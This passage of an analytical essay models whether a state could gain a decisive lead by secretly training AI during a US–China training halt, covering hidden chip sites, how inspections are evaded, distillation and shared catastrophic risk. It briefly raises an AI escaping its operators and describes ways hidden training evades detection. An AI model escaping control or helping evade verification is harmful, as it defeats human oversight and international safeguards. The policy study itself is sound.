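| To start a war or a major operation | Little, since preparations usually take days or weeks | Negative or close to zero |
| To choose targets in a fast battle | Possibly the engagement | Positive |
| To shoot down an incoming missile | Possibly the ship | Strongly positive |

As with nuclear launch, a state loses little by leaving the decision to start a war to humans, even if its rival secretly gives that decision to a machine. An invasion or a large air campaign takes so long to prepare that a few minutes for a human decision hardly matter, and a machine that started one by mistake would do enormous damage to its own side. The most likely exceptions are attacks that depend on a brief opportunity, such as a cyberattack on a network that the enemy is about to repair.

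McGuire is therefore probably right about how a battle is fought but too pessimistic about the decision to begin one. Bessent's claim that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries is plausible if the understanding covers only the order to launch a major operation, but wrong if it covers every target a machine selects. If negotiators write the understanding down, they could limit it to orders that begin hostilities and leave out missile defence. Each country could then keep its word and lose little, even if it suspected the other of cheating.

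## Whether a secret AI lead could be decisive

The worst outcome for a state that observes a training halt is that its rival secretly continues training and gains AI so much better that the complying state can no longer defend itself. S, the complying state's payoff when its rival cheats, would then be near its minimum. If a secret lead could never give the rival that much advantage, the complying state might still lose markets, influence or a regional war, but not its independence.

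### From a better model to domination

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder dominate the world completely. He thought that whether the leading project gained one would depend on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before any rival started. If it took years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

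For a state that secretly breaks a halt to end up dominating its rival, all of the following must happen:

1. It hides enough chips to keep improving its models.
2. The better models speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows into a large one.
3. The resulting AI designs weapons or cyberattacks far superior to the rival's.
4. The state builds and deploys them before the rival catches up.
5. They prevent the rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons.
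6. The rival doesn't find and stop the project in time.

The steps from a secret AI lead to a decisive advantage are linked, because AI that improved very fast would also help to design weapons and run factories. If there is a 10 percent chance of such rapid improvement, and every other step would follow from it, the danger of a decisive lead is at least 10 percent. Giving each step an even chance and treating them as independent would put the danger below 2 percent.

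A state that races may also end up facing a rival with a decisive lead, so complying adds less risk than the total danger of being dominated. For example, if the chance of being dominated were 5 percent for a state that races and 8 percent for one that keeps the halt while its rival cheats, complying would add only 3 percentage points. Complying could even lower the risk, because a rival that has to hide can use only a fraction of the chips it would use in an open race.

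### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI report that their models do a growing share of the work of building new ones. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. In September it estimated that Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

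Both companies are assessing themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. The tools have improved greatly since then, but Help Net Security (2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

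A share of the work also differs from a gain in speed. If AI did a share *f* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would speed up by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *f*)

Automating 26 percent of research work speeds it up by a factor of only 1.35. The factor reaches 5 at 80 percent and 100 at 99 percent, so a very large speedup requires automating almost all of the work. Even then, experiments may have to wait for chips.

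AI has improved faster since 2024. METR found in January 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The best score on the Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. More chips and new training methods could explain much of this speedup. The index rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the jump in automated research during 2026 had not yet visibly accelerated the index's growth. Any effect might appear only in later models, which that research helped to build.

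### What six hidden months are worth

At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, six months of secret training would add about 7 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and GPT-5. GPT-5 was clearly better, but it would not have let one nuclear power conquer another that had only o1.

The starting position matters too. McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind, which would be about 10 points. If China secretly trained at full speed for six months while the United States stopped, China would still be about 3 points behind. If the United States cheated while China stopped, the American lead would grow to about 17 points.

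These figures assume that progress keeps its usual speed. Suppose instead that AI research feeds on itself, so that the speed starts at *v* points a year and doubles every *w* years. After *t* years the hidden project has gained

(*vw* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*w*) − 1)

The table uses a starting speed of 15 points and a doubling time of six months. In the last column, the hidden project is assumed to start at a tenth of the normal speed because it is short of chips.

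| Time hidden | Steady progress | Speed doubles every six months | Same, from a tenth of normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| 1 year | 15 points | 32 points | 3 points |
| 2 years | 30 points | 162 points | 16 points |

For comparison, the index rose by 41 points in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. We can infer little from a gain of 162 points except that the lead would be huge, because it is so far outside anything Epoch has measured. With steady progress, doubling the detection lag doubles the lead, but with accelerating progress, a lag of two years instead of one makes the lead five times as large. A complying state that expects strong feedback should therefore be willing to give up much more for early detection.

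The last column is reassuring only if the cheater is short of chips. It also relies on the assumption that research can keep accelerating without more chips, which may overstate the cheater's progress.

### How many chips a state could hide

Under a halt without inspections, a cheater would hardly need to hide its chips, because it could train a model in an ordinary data centre and claim to be using them to answer customers' questions. Inspectors with power measurements could probably catch this. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a statistical test catches most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise still goes undetected about one time in seven after a day, but it needs 93 percent more computing to produce an equally good model.

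A cheater facing such inspections would do better to use a site that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how large that site could be, measured in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or a hotel's. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

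Satellites can find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. This limit comes from a single study, in which a program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger number would be difficult.

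Electricity use is a weak clue by itself, because factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. A state could also spread its chips out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart think it likely that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips each and train one model across many of them. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. They think a state could secretly arrange even the hundreds of megawatts that a large distributed run needs.

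Sales records offer another way to estimate how many chips might be missing. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Outsiders can't count smuggled chips precisely. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites reports from six news outlets, which together suggest that tens to hundreds of thousands were smuggled in 2024.

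The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, wrote Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI development. The group also estimated how much AI computing China could divert before such a deal, and a comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate. If China started a year before the deal and the United States enforced the plan competently, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group gives this range an 80 percent probability.

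Its median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is within the range only if the world has more than 100 million H100-equivalents, about five times Epoch's current count. The same percentages of today's total would be about 20,000 to 280,000, closer to the other estimates.

Even a small share of the world's chips can train a large model. The table shows how long hidden chips would need, at full speed, for 10²⁷ operations, which is the ceiling on a training run in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare:

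| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time at full speed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 4 months |
| 1.5 million | 8 days |

Real runs often achieve less than half of full speed, so 100,000 chips might take ten months. Researchers also use many chips for the experiments that come before a run.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, reports the group's calculation that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects.

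These claims come from the same group and apply to an agreement under which AI keeps advancing. In Plan A, the two countries repeatedly raise a shared limit on AI ability, so a hidden project has to get ahead of legal projects that have far more chips. A complete halt would leave the complying state more exposed to a small hidden project, because the project would only have to pass a fixed level and the state would have no newer AI to defend itself with.

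### How long a project could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how large a hidden site could be, but don't estimate how long it would stay hidden. As an illustration with invented detection rates, if the other side had a 5 percent chance of finding the project each month, the project would have a 54 percent chance of staying hidden for a year and would stay hidden for 20 months on average. If the monthly chance were 10 percent, those figures would fall to 28 percent and 10 months.

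Spreading chips over many sites makes each site harder to detect, but it also gives inspectors more sites to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that inspecting a single site can produce evidence that exposes the whole operation. Suppose a project has 20 sites and inspectors have a 1 percent chance of finding each one in any month. If finding one exposes the rest, the project has an 18 percent chance of being exposed each month. A careful cheater could lower that risk by having each site buy its own equipment and know nothing about the others.

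Informants can reveal a secret AI project even if it has no visible cooling tower. If each of 500 employees has a 0.5 percent chance of talking to a foreign government in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 92 percent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, lists whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip as methods that could work even against small clusters. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, predicts that human sources will become more valuable as AI fills other channels with disinformation. However, a state can screen its staff and hide the computers' purpose from most of them.

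The complying state can't count on noticing the new AI itself. Baker and colleagues observe that a cheater that used its AI only inside one organisation, for example to do more AI research, would delay the wider effects that might give it away. Using the AI for AI research would also produce the most feedback, with the AI helping to build better AI.

China has some advantages in looking for a secret American project. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's staff map American sites from satellite images, building permits and other public documents. There would probably be fewer such documents about a secret Chinese site. But American companies own far more chips, so if each country hid 1 percent of its chips, the American project would be much larger.

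A member of AI Futures argues in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has taken over much of AI research. AI would then greatly speed up the hidden project's research from the start. An early deal would also give governments time to count chips before a cheater had much reason to divert them. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American officials use their AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

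### From better AI to a disarmed rival

Even if the project stays hidden and produces far better AI, its owner still has to turn this into power over a nuclear-armed state. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", where a state could defeat its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", where it would no longer have to fear them. AI might give a state a monopoly by locating submarines and mobile missiles, deceiving an enemy about what is happening, or making missile defences that stop any retaliation.

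*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of how faster science could threaten submarines. In its scenario, AI makes research on underwater sensing ten times faster by 2030, so the field makes a century's worth of progress by 2040. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines, but the science of finding them would already be fifty years ahead of where, at the normal pace of research, it would have been when they retired.

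At the same speed, one hidden year would yield ten years of research. The cheater would then have to manufacture the sensors and spread them across the oceans, which would take time and be hard to hide. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends less on the technology than on how well they absorb it. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues this more broadly in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects AI to advance unevenly and many of its benefits to take years to arrive, because people must check discoveries and manufacture goods. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that superintelligence could speed up all military innovation. Cyberattacks are the clearest exception to the delay, since they need no new factories.

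In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could make a nuclear war safe to start. He argues that an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, other ways to deliver a bomb, and computers cut off from networks.

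A simple calculation shows how high the standard is. Suppose the defender has 200 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average two survive, and the attacker has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent per launcher, the attacker still faces an 18 percent risk that at least one survives. In practice the failures would probably be linked, because one wrong assumption about the defender could spare many launchers at once.

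China's nuclear force is smaller than America's, so a secret American lead is more likely to threaten China's ability to retaliate than a secret Chinese lead is to threaten America's. Beijing may therefore put a lower value on S than Washington does, even for a lead of the same size.

The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which is one historical test of whether a large technological lead is decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed using them against the Soviet Union to prevent its rise. The United States did not, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb. This was partly because American leaders did not want such a war, so the case is weaker evidence about what a government determined to dominate could have done.

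A lead can also be dangerous when it isn't decisive. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, writes that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government that discovered its rival had been hiding a project for a year would have to guess how far the project had got. If the government feared it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent, it might attack while it still could.

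### Whether the victim could stop the project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose sabotage as a deterrent, which could range from cyberattacks that quietly degrade a training run to strikes on data centres. They think the threat of sabotage already exists, because data centres are relatively easy to damage. To keep sabotage from causing a wider war, they propose clear escalation ladders, data centres far from cities and enough openness for each side to see what the other is doing.

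TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which warned that relatively cheap attacks could disable top AI data centres for months. Such a delay would help the attacker about as much as the hidden training in the six-month example.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that either country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that leaders would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could also block it. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other in constant fear, which Mazarr thinks would make war more likely.

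His objection about hundreds of targets is strongest when both countries are racing openly. Under a monitored halt, the victim would need to disable only the hidden project, which might occupy a few sites. But the victim could sabotage the project only after detecting it, and if the sites were many and scattered, it might destroy some and miss the rest. The victim would often do better to announce what it had found and restart its own training, unless it believed the cheater was about to gain a decisive lead.

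Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while they improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI and make their societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. Better cyber defences and nuclear forces that can survive an attack would reduce what a complying state could lose to a hidden project.

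However, one of Mazarr's measures would make a halt harder to verify. He suggests concealing and dispersing some AI systems to protect them from attack, and an inspector could not easily tell a data centre hidden for protection from one hidden for cheating.

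## How quickly a secret lead would leak to the other side

A cheater could lose its lead without any sabotage if its rival soon learned to build the same AI. So far, Chinese developers have matched the performance of American companies' models within about half a year of release. If a secret lead leaked that fast, a state that kept to a training halt would never fall far behind. In RAND's model of the race, a faster leak raises B, the value of arriving second, and so lowers exposure.

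Suppose a hidden project gains *v* points a year on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and the complying state matches each gain *L* years after the cheater makes it. If they start level, after *t* years the cheater leads by

*v* × min(*t*, *L*)

At the recent pace of 15 points a year, two years of secret training produce a lead of 30 points if nothing leaks. If each advance leaks six months after it is made, the lead stops growing at 7.5 points, however long the project stays hidden.

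### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose parameters stay private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. The average gap in scores was 8 points. At 15 points a year, that is about six months of progress, which fits the stricter figure better.

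In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tests the cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched one released nearly seven months before it. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

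Since many of the best open models are Chinese, the gap between the two countries is similar. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, estimates it with a set of benchmarks that includes some it keeps private. The non-profit behind 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the latest of these estimates:

| Date | Models compared with American ones | Chinese lag | Source |
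|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI (2026) |
| December 2026 | Best Chinese models | 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |

A gap of six to eight months seems more likely than one of two months, though some tests make it look much smaller. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an October finding from Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model scored just 3 percent below the best American one on LiveBench, a public benchmark. But a percentage difference on one test doesn't convert into months. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps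 because their developers tune them to the public ones.

### What these months measure

The six-month lag reflects Chinese developers' own work as well as what they learned from American companies, because they trained their own models throughout this period. It therefore doesn't measure how long a secret takes to leak. A state that had halted its training would no longer be doing its own development work.

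The measurements also begin when a company releases a model, which may be months after training ends. Epoch leaves out models without enough public test results, so the comparison doesn't include models that developers keep in-house.

The figures still give some evidence of leakage. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, which makes a gap of half a year surprisingly small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways developers with a tenth of their rivals' computing power could stay close: inventing better methods faster, copying their rivals' methods, or training on the output of their rivals' models. Epoch doubts that the first two help poorer developers much more than richer ones, since ideas flow both ways and richer developers can run more experiments. It thinks training on rivals' output probably narrows the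 gap several-fold without closing it.

### Learning from a rival's model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on many answers or task demonstrations from a strong "teacher" model. The student learns to produce similar answers without the developer having to repeat all the work that went into the teacher. A student with 14 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 model, scored 94 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97 percent. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 percent on the same benchmark, but only 29 percent on harder competition problems, where R1 scored 80 percent.

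Epoch says about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) can be enough to distil R1. It estimates that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. But a model probably can't learn to reason well across many kinds of task from distillation alone. It also needs large amounts of its own trial-and-error training.

In 2026, American officials and companies repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities. In July, Bessent wrote that if covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to the Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. (The Entity List restricts foreign organisations' access to American technology.)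 In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale", probably with their government's knowledge, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024.

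China's Ministry of Commerce called the US distillation charges groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private talks in July. A US official told Reuters that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

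The two governments disagree mainly about whether distillation is legitimate, but exposure depends on how much ability it transfers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation from American models had become common in Chinese industry. The review does not establish how much of China's progress depends on it.

Dangerous skills may not transfer as well as ordinary ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never used one to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible because public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, so they would supply few good examples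 to copy. However, CAISI found GLM-5.2 only four months behind on cyber skills, less than its overall lag, and Kimi K3 was compared with newer American models, which had just made an unusually large jump.

### A secret model has no customers

Even a determined company finds it hard to stop distillation while it sells access to its model. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, points out that Chinese users reach blocked American tools through a grey market of middlemen, and that after privacy complaints Anthropic withdrew hidden code that tracked users' locations. People can also skip the model and buy records of others' conversations with it (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Thorbecke doubts that a few American companies can contain this knowledge in the long run.

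A government that trained a model in secret could protect its lead much more easily than a company that sells access to its model. Nobody outside the project could query the model, and there would be no customer conversations to buy. The best-supported channel through which a lead might leak would therefore be closed in the case that a complying state fears most.

Recent events may show how much followers depend on access to the leaders' models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation and were hiding more of their models' reasoning. It suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. This is a forecast. Any increase would also have more than one cause, because Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

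### The channels that remain

A complying state also has to be able to use what leaks. If it has stopped training, learning how its rival built a better model doesn't give it one:

| Channel | Does it reach a secret model? | Can a state use it during a training halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading an open model | No | Yes, by running the model |
| Distillation | No | Yes, if the halt permits small training runs |
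| Stealing the model's weights | Yes, if a spy or hacker gets in | Yes, if it has enough chips to run the model |
| Recruiting staff | Possibly | Little, until it restarts training |
| Reading published ideas | Only if the project publishes | Little, until it restarts training |
| Rediscovering the methods | Yes | Slowly, because it can run few experiments |

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow some distillation, which means training a "student" model on another model's outputs. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens takes less than 10²¹ operations, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is well below the 10²² at which the draft would require approval. A complying state could therefore learn legally from a model that its rival had sold in breach of the treaty, if it already had a suitable student model.

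Theft could transfer more of the lead than any of the other channels, but how often it would succeed is hard to estimate because successful thieves have good reason to stay quiet. Weights would probably be harder to steal from a hidden government project than from a company, since the project could keep them on computers with no outside connection, while a company has to keep its model running for millions of customers. If the complying state's spies did reach the weights, it would learn of the violation at the same time.

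Researchers carry ideas with them when they change jobs, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. But Epoch says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay, which limits how much they take back to China. A government could also forbid staff on a secret project to travel or work elsewhere.

Published results help rivals even when they leave out important details. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers built similar models within months. In both cases, the followers knew that the method worked, so they could pursue it with some confidence. A secret project would not give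 its rival this signal, but its researchers could still read everything the rival published.

Without that signal, the complying state would have to rediscover the method. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and a strict halt would forbid many of them. The state would probably not begin this work in earnest until it had detected the violation and resumed training. Epoch assumes that even a developer who instantly knew how to copy a rival's method would need about three months to train a new model. A state that detected a hidden project after a year would therefore be behind for at least 15 months, and for 19 if copying took as long as it did with AlphaFold 2. The cheater would keep improving its models in the meantime.

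### Would a Chinese secret reach America?

Every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023 came from the United States, so the measured lags describe how quickly China follows America. There has been no Chinese lead, so nobody has measured how long American companies would take to match one.

Some knowledge also flows from Chinese developers to American ones. Tom's Hardware relays a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Chinese developers make this easy by publishing their models' weights, but they would not publish the weights of a secret model. Beijing could also end this openness for other models. Thorbecke cites a July Reuters report that it was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

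Qian found that some Americans still worry that China has a hidden advantage that benchmarks miss. China's short lag neither supports nor refutes this, because it is measured only on models that outsiders can test. If the worry proved justified, Americans would have far more chips than China for reproducing the method once they knew which one had worked.

China would be in a weaker position if the United States cheated. Its developers have kept up partly by learning from American products, and a secret American training run would give them no product to learn from. So Beijing has reason to fear a secret American lead more than the present gap of about six months would suggest.

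### Gains that spread and gains that stay

By August 2026, Chinese models could do useful work as well as pass tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other multistep tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. A complying state that obtained such a model would share much of the model's economic value.

A complying state that matched its rival's model would not gain its rival's data centres. If two countries had the same model but one had 16 times as many chips to run it on, that country could use about 16 times as many copies for research or cyberattacks. Military strength spreads even more slowly because it also requires equipment and training. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model that catches up in those cyber tests may not have caught up at attacking a guarded military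 system.

Diffusion limits a cheater most when it breaks a training pledge to make money. To earn much from a better model, it has to let customers use the model, and the complying state can then buy access, distil the model or notice signs of a breach. Evidence from 2026 suggests that most of the lead in ordinary skills would last between four and eight months if the complying state could resume training.

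The protection largely disappears if the cheater uses its model only inside a closed project, especially to do more AI research. The cheater gives up sales, but a government seeking military power may accept that. In the formula for the lead, *L* then depends mostly on spies and inspectors, and how fast commercial models spread is a poor guide to it.

Some uses fall between these two cases because their results become public even if the model stays secret. A cheater that used a secret model to repair widely used software would reveal some of the flaws it had found, because others can work out a flaw from the published fix. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. If the cheater saved the flaws for an attack instead, the other side might learn nothing until the attack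 began.

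## Whether a cheater can escape the risks it creates

A secret project can keep its gains from leaking to a rival, but it may not be able to contain its dangers. If a hurried training run produced an AI that escaped its operators, or a badly tested model helped someone start a pandemic, both countries could suffer, including the one that broke the pledge. This shared danger gives a rival a reason to comply, which suggests that a safety pledge needs less enforcement than a limit on missiles. Whether it also reduces what a complying state loses if its rival cheats anyway is a separate question.

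### Three effects of a shared danger

In RAND's model of the race, both countries face greater danger if either one accelerates. In the earlier example, arriving first was worth 100 points and arriving second 20, and a cautious country had a 30 percent chance of beating a reckless one. With those numbers, a state gains 16 points by accelerating, not counting the danger.

Abraham and colleagues assumed that a second reckless country adds no danger. To drop that assumption, let c₁ be the cost to each country if one of them races, and c₂ the cost if both do. Then

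T − R = 16 − c₁

R − S = 16 + c₁

P − S = 16 − (c₂ − c₁)

The first line is the rival's temptation to cheat, which falls as racing alone becomes more dangerous. The second is betrayal loss, which rises by the same amount because the complying state also suffers from the cheater's accidents. The third is exposure, which falls only if the second racer adds to the danger.

| | Second racer adds 0 | Second racer adds 10 | Second racer adds 20 |
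|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if one races (c₁) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost if both race (c₂) | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| T | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| R | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| P | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| S | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Exposure (P − S) | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Betrayal loss (R − S) | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Confidence needed in the rival | 80% | 60% | None |

In the last column, a state should keep the pledge even if it knows its rival is cheating, because it gets 24 points by complying and only 20 by racing too. But it still loses 36 of the 60 points it would have gotten from a working agreement.

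A cheater may be able to exploit its rival's reluctance to race. Suppose one racer lowers each country's payoff by only 10 points and two racers lower it by 30. If its rival races, a state still does 4 points better by complying than by racing too, but it now gains 6 by cheating a rival that complies. This is a game of Chicken, so the cheater can race openly and rely on the other country to hold back. Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken generally unrealistic for AGI, because in their model it requires that a cautious country be more likely than a reckless one to develop AGI first. If the second racer adds more danger than the first, Chicken can arise without that assumption.

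### Harm at home and harm abroad

A project's accidents can hurt its own country, other countries or both. Let *h* be the harm that a reckless project does at home and *e* the harm it does to the other country. If the harms from two projects simply add up, then

T − R = P − S = 16 − *h*

R − S = 16 + *e*

As with safety tests, a state's choice therefore depends only on the harm at home. Harm that crosses the border adds to the other country's betrayal loss but doesn't deter the cheater.

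| Where the harm falls | *h* | *e* | Exposure | Betrayal loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly on the cheater | 20 | 5 | −4 | 21 | No |
| Equally on both | 20 | 20 | −4 | 36 | No |
| Mainly on the other country | 5 | 20 | 11 | 36 | Yes |

Many harms belong in the first row. If a government installs an unreliable system in its hospitals or power grid, its own citizens suffer most when the system fails. This is the best case for the complying state. It loses less than it would from a danger that both countries share, and its rival has just as much reason to be careful.

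An engineered pandemic is closer to the second row, although a country with better hospitals and earlier warning might suffer less. The third row is the dangerous one, because a country that could shift the risks of uncontrolled AI onto others would have little reason to fear its own recklessness. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that one country may be better at this than another.

### How much danger a second project adds

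In the RAND example, complying while the rival cheats is the better choice only if a second racer would add more than 16 points of harm. Suppose a catastrophe would do 400 points of harm to each country. The 20 points of harm from one racer then correspond to a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If a second project has an independent 5 percent chance, the total rises to 9.75 percent, which adds 19 points of harm, slightly more than the 16 needed.

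The two risks may not be independent. If both projects rely on the same method of controlling their AI, and the method doesn't work, the first project is enough to cause the catastrophe. The complying state would then have given up its 16 points without reducing the danger, because racing too would have added none.

The danger may also come only from the first AI to arrive. If both countries race, the harm is 40. A state that stays cautious still has a 30 percent chance of arriving first with a safer system, which lowers the harm by 12, to 28, and leaves an exposure of 4. A state that halted completely would have no system that could arrive first, so it would not get even this reduction.

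Competition could push the figure the other way. Two countries that can see each other racing may both cut their testing, whereas a lone cheater with a comfortable lead can take its time. But a secret project has fewer outsiders to point out its mistakes, and it may hurry because it expects to be found out.

Several kinds of evidence would help to settle how much a second racer adds:

- Tests of many developers' models could show whether they fail in the same situations or in different ones.
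- Records of safety work could show whether developers test less when a competitor is close behind.
- A shared log of accidents and near misses could show whether serious failures rise in step with the number of advanced projects.

Even good records would mostly describe small accidents, and governments would have to guess how far the pattern holds for a catastrophe.

### When agents got out

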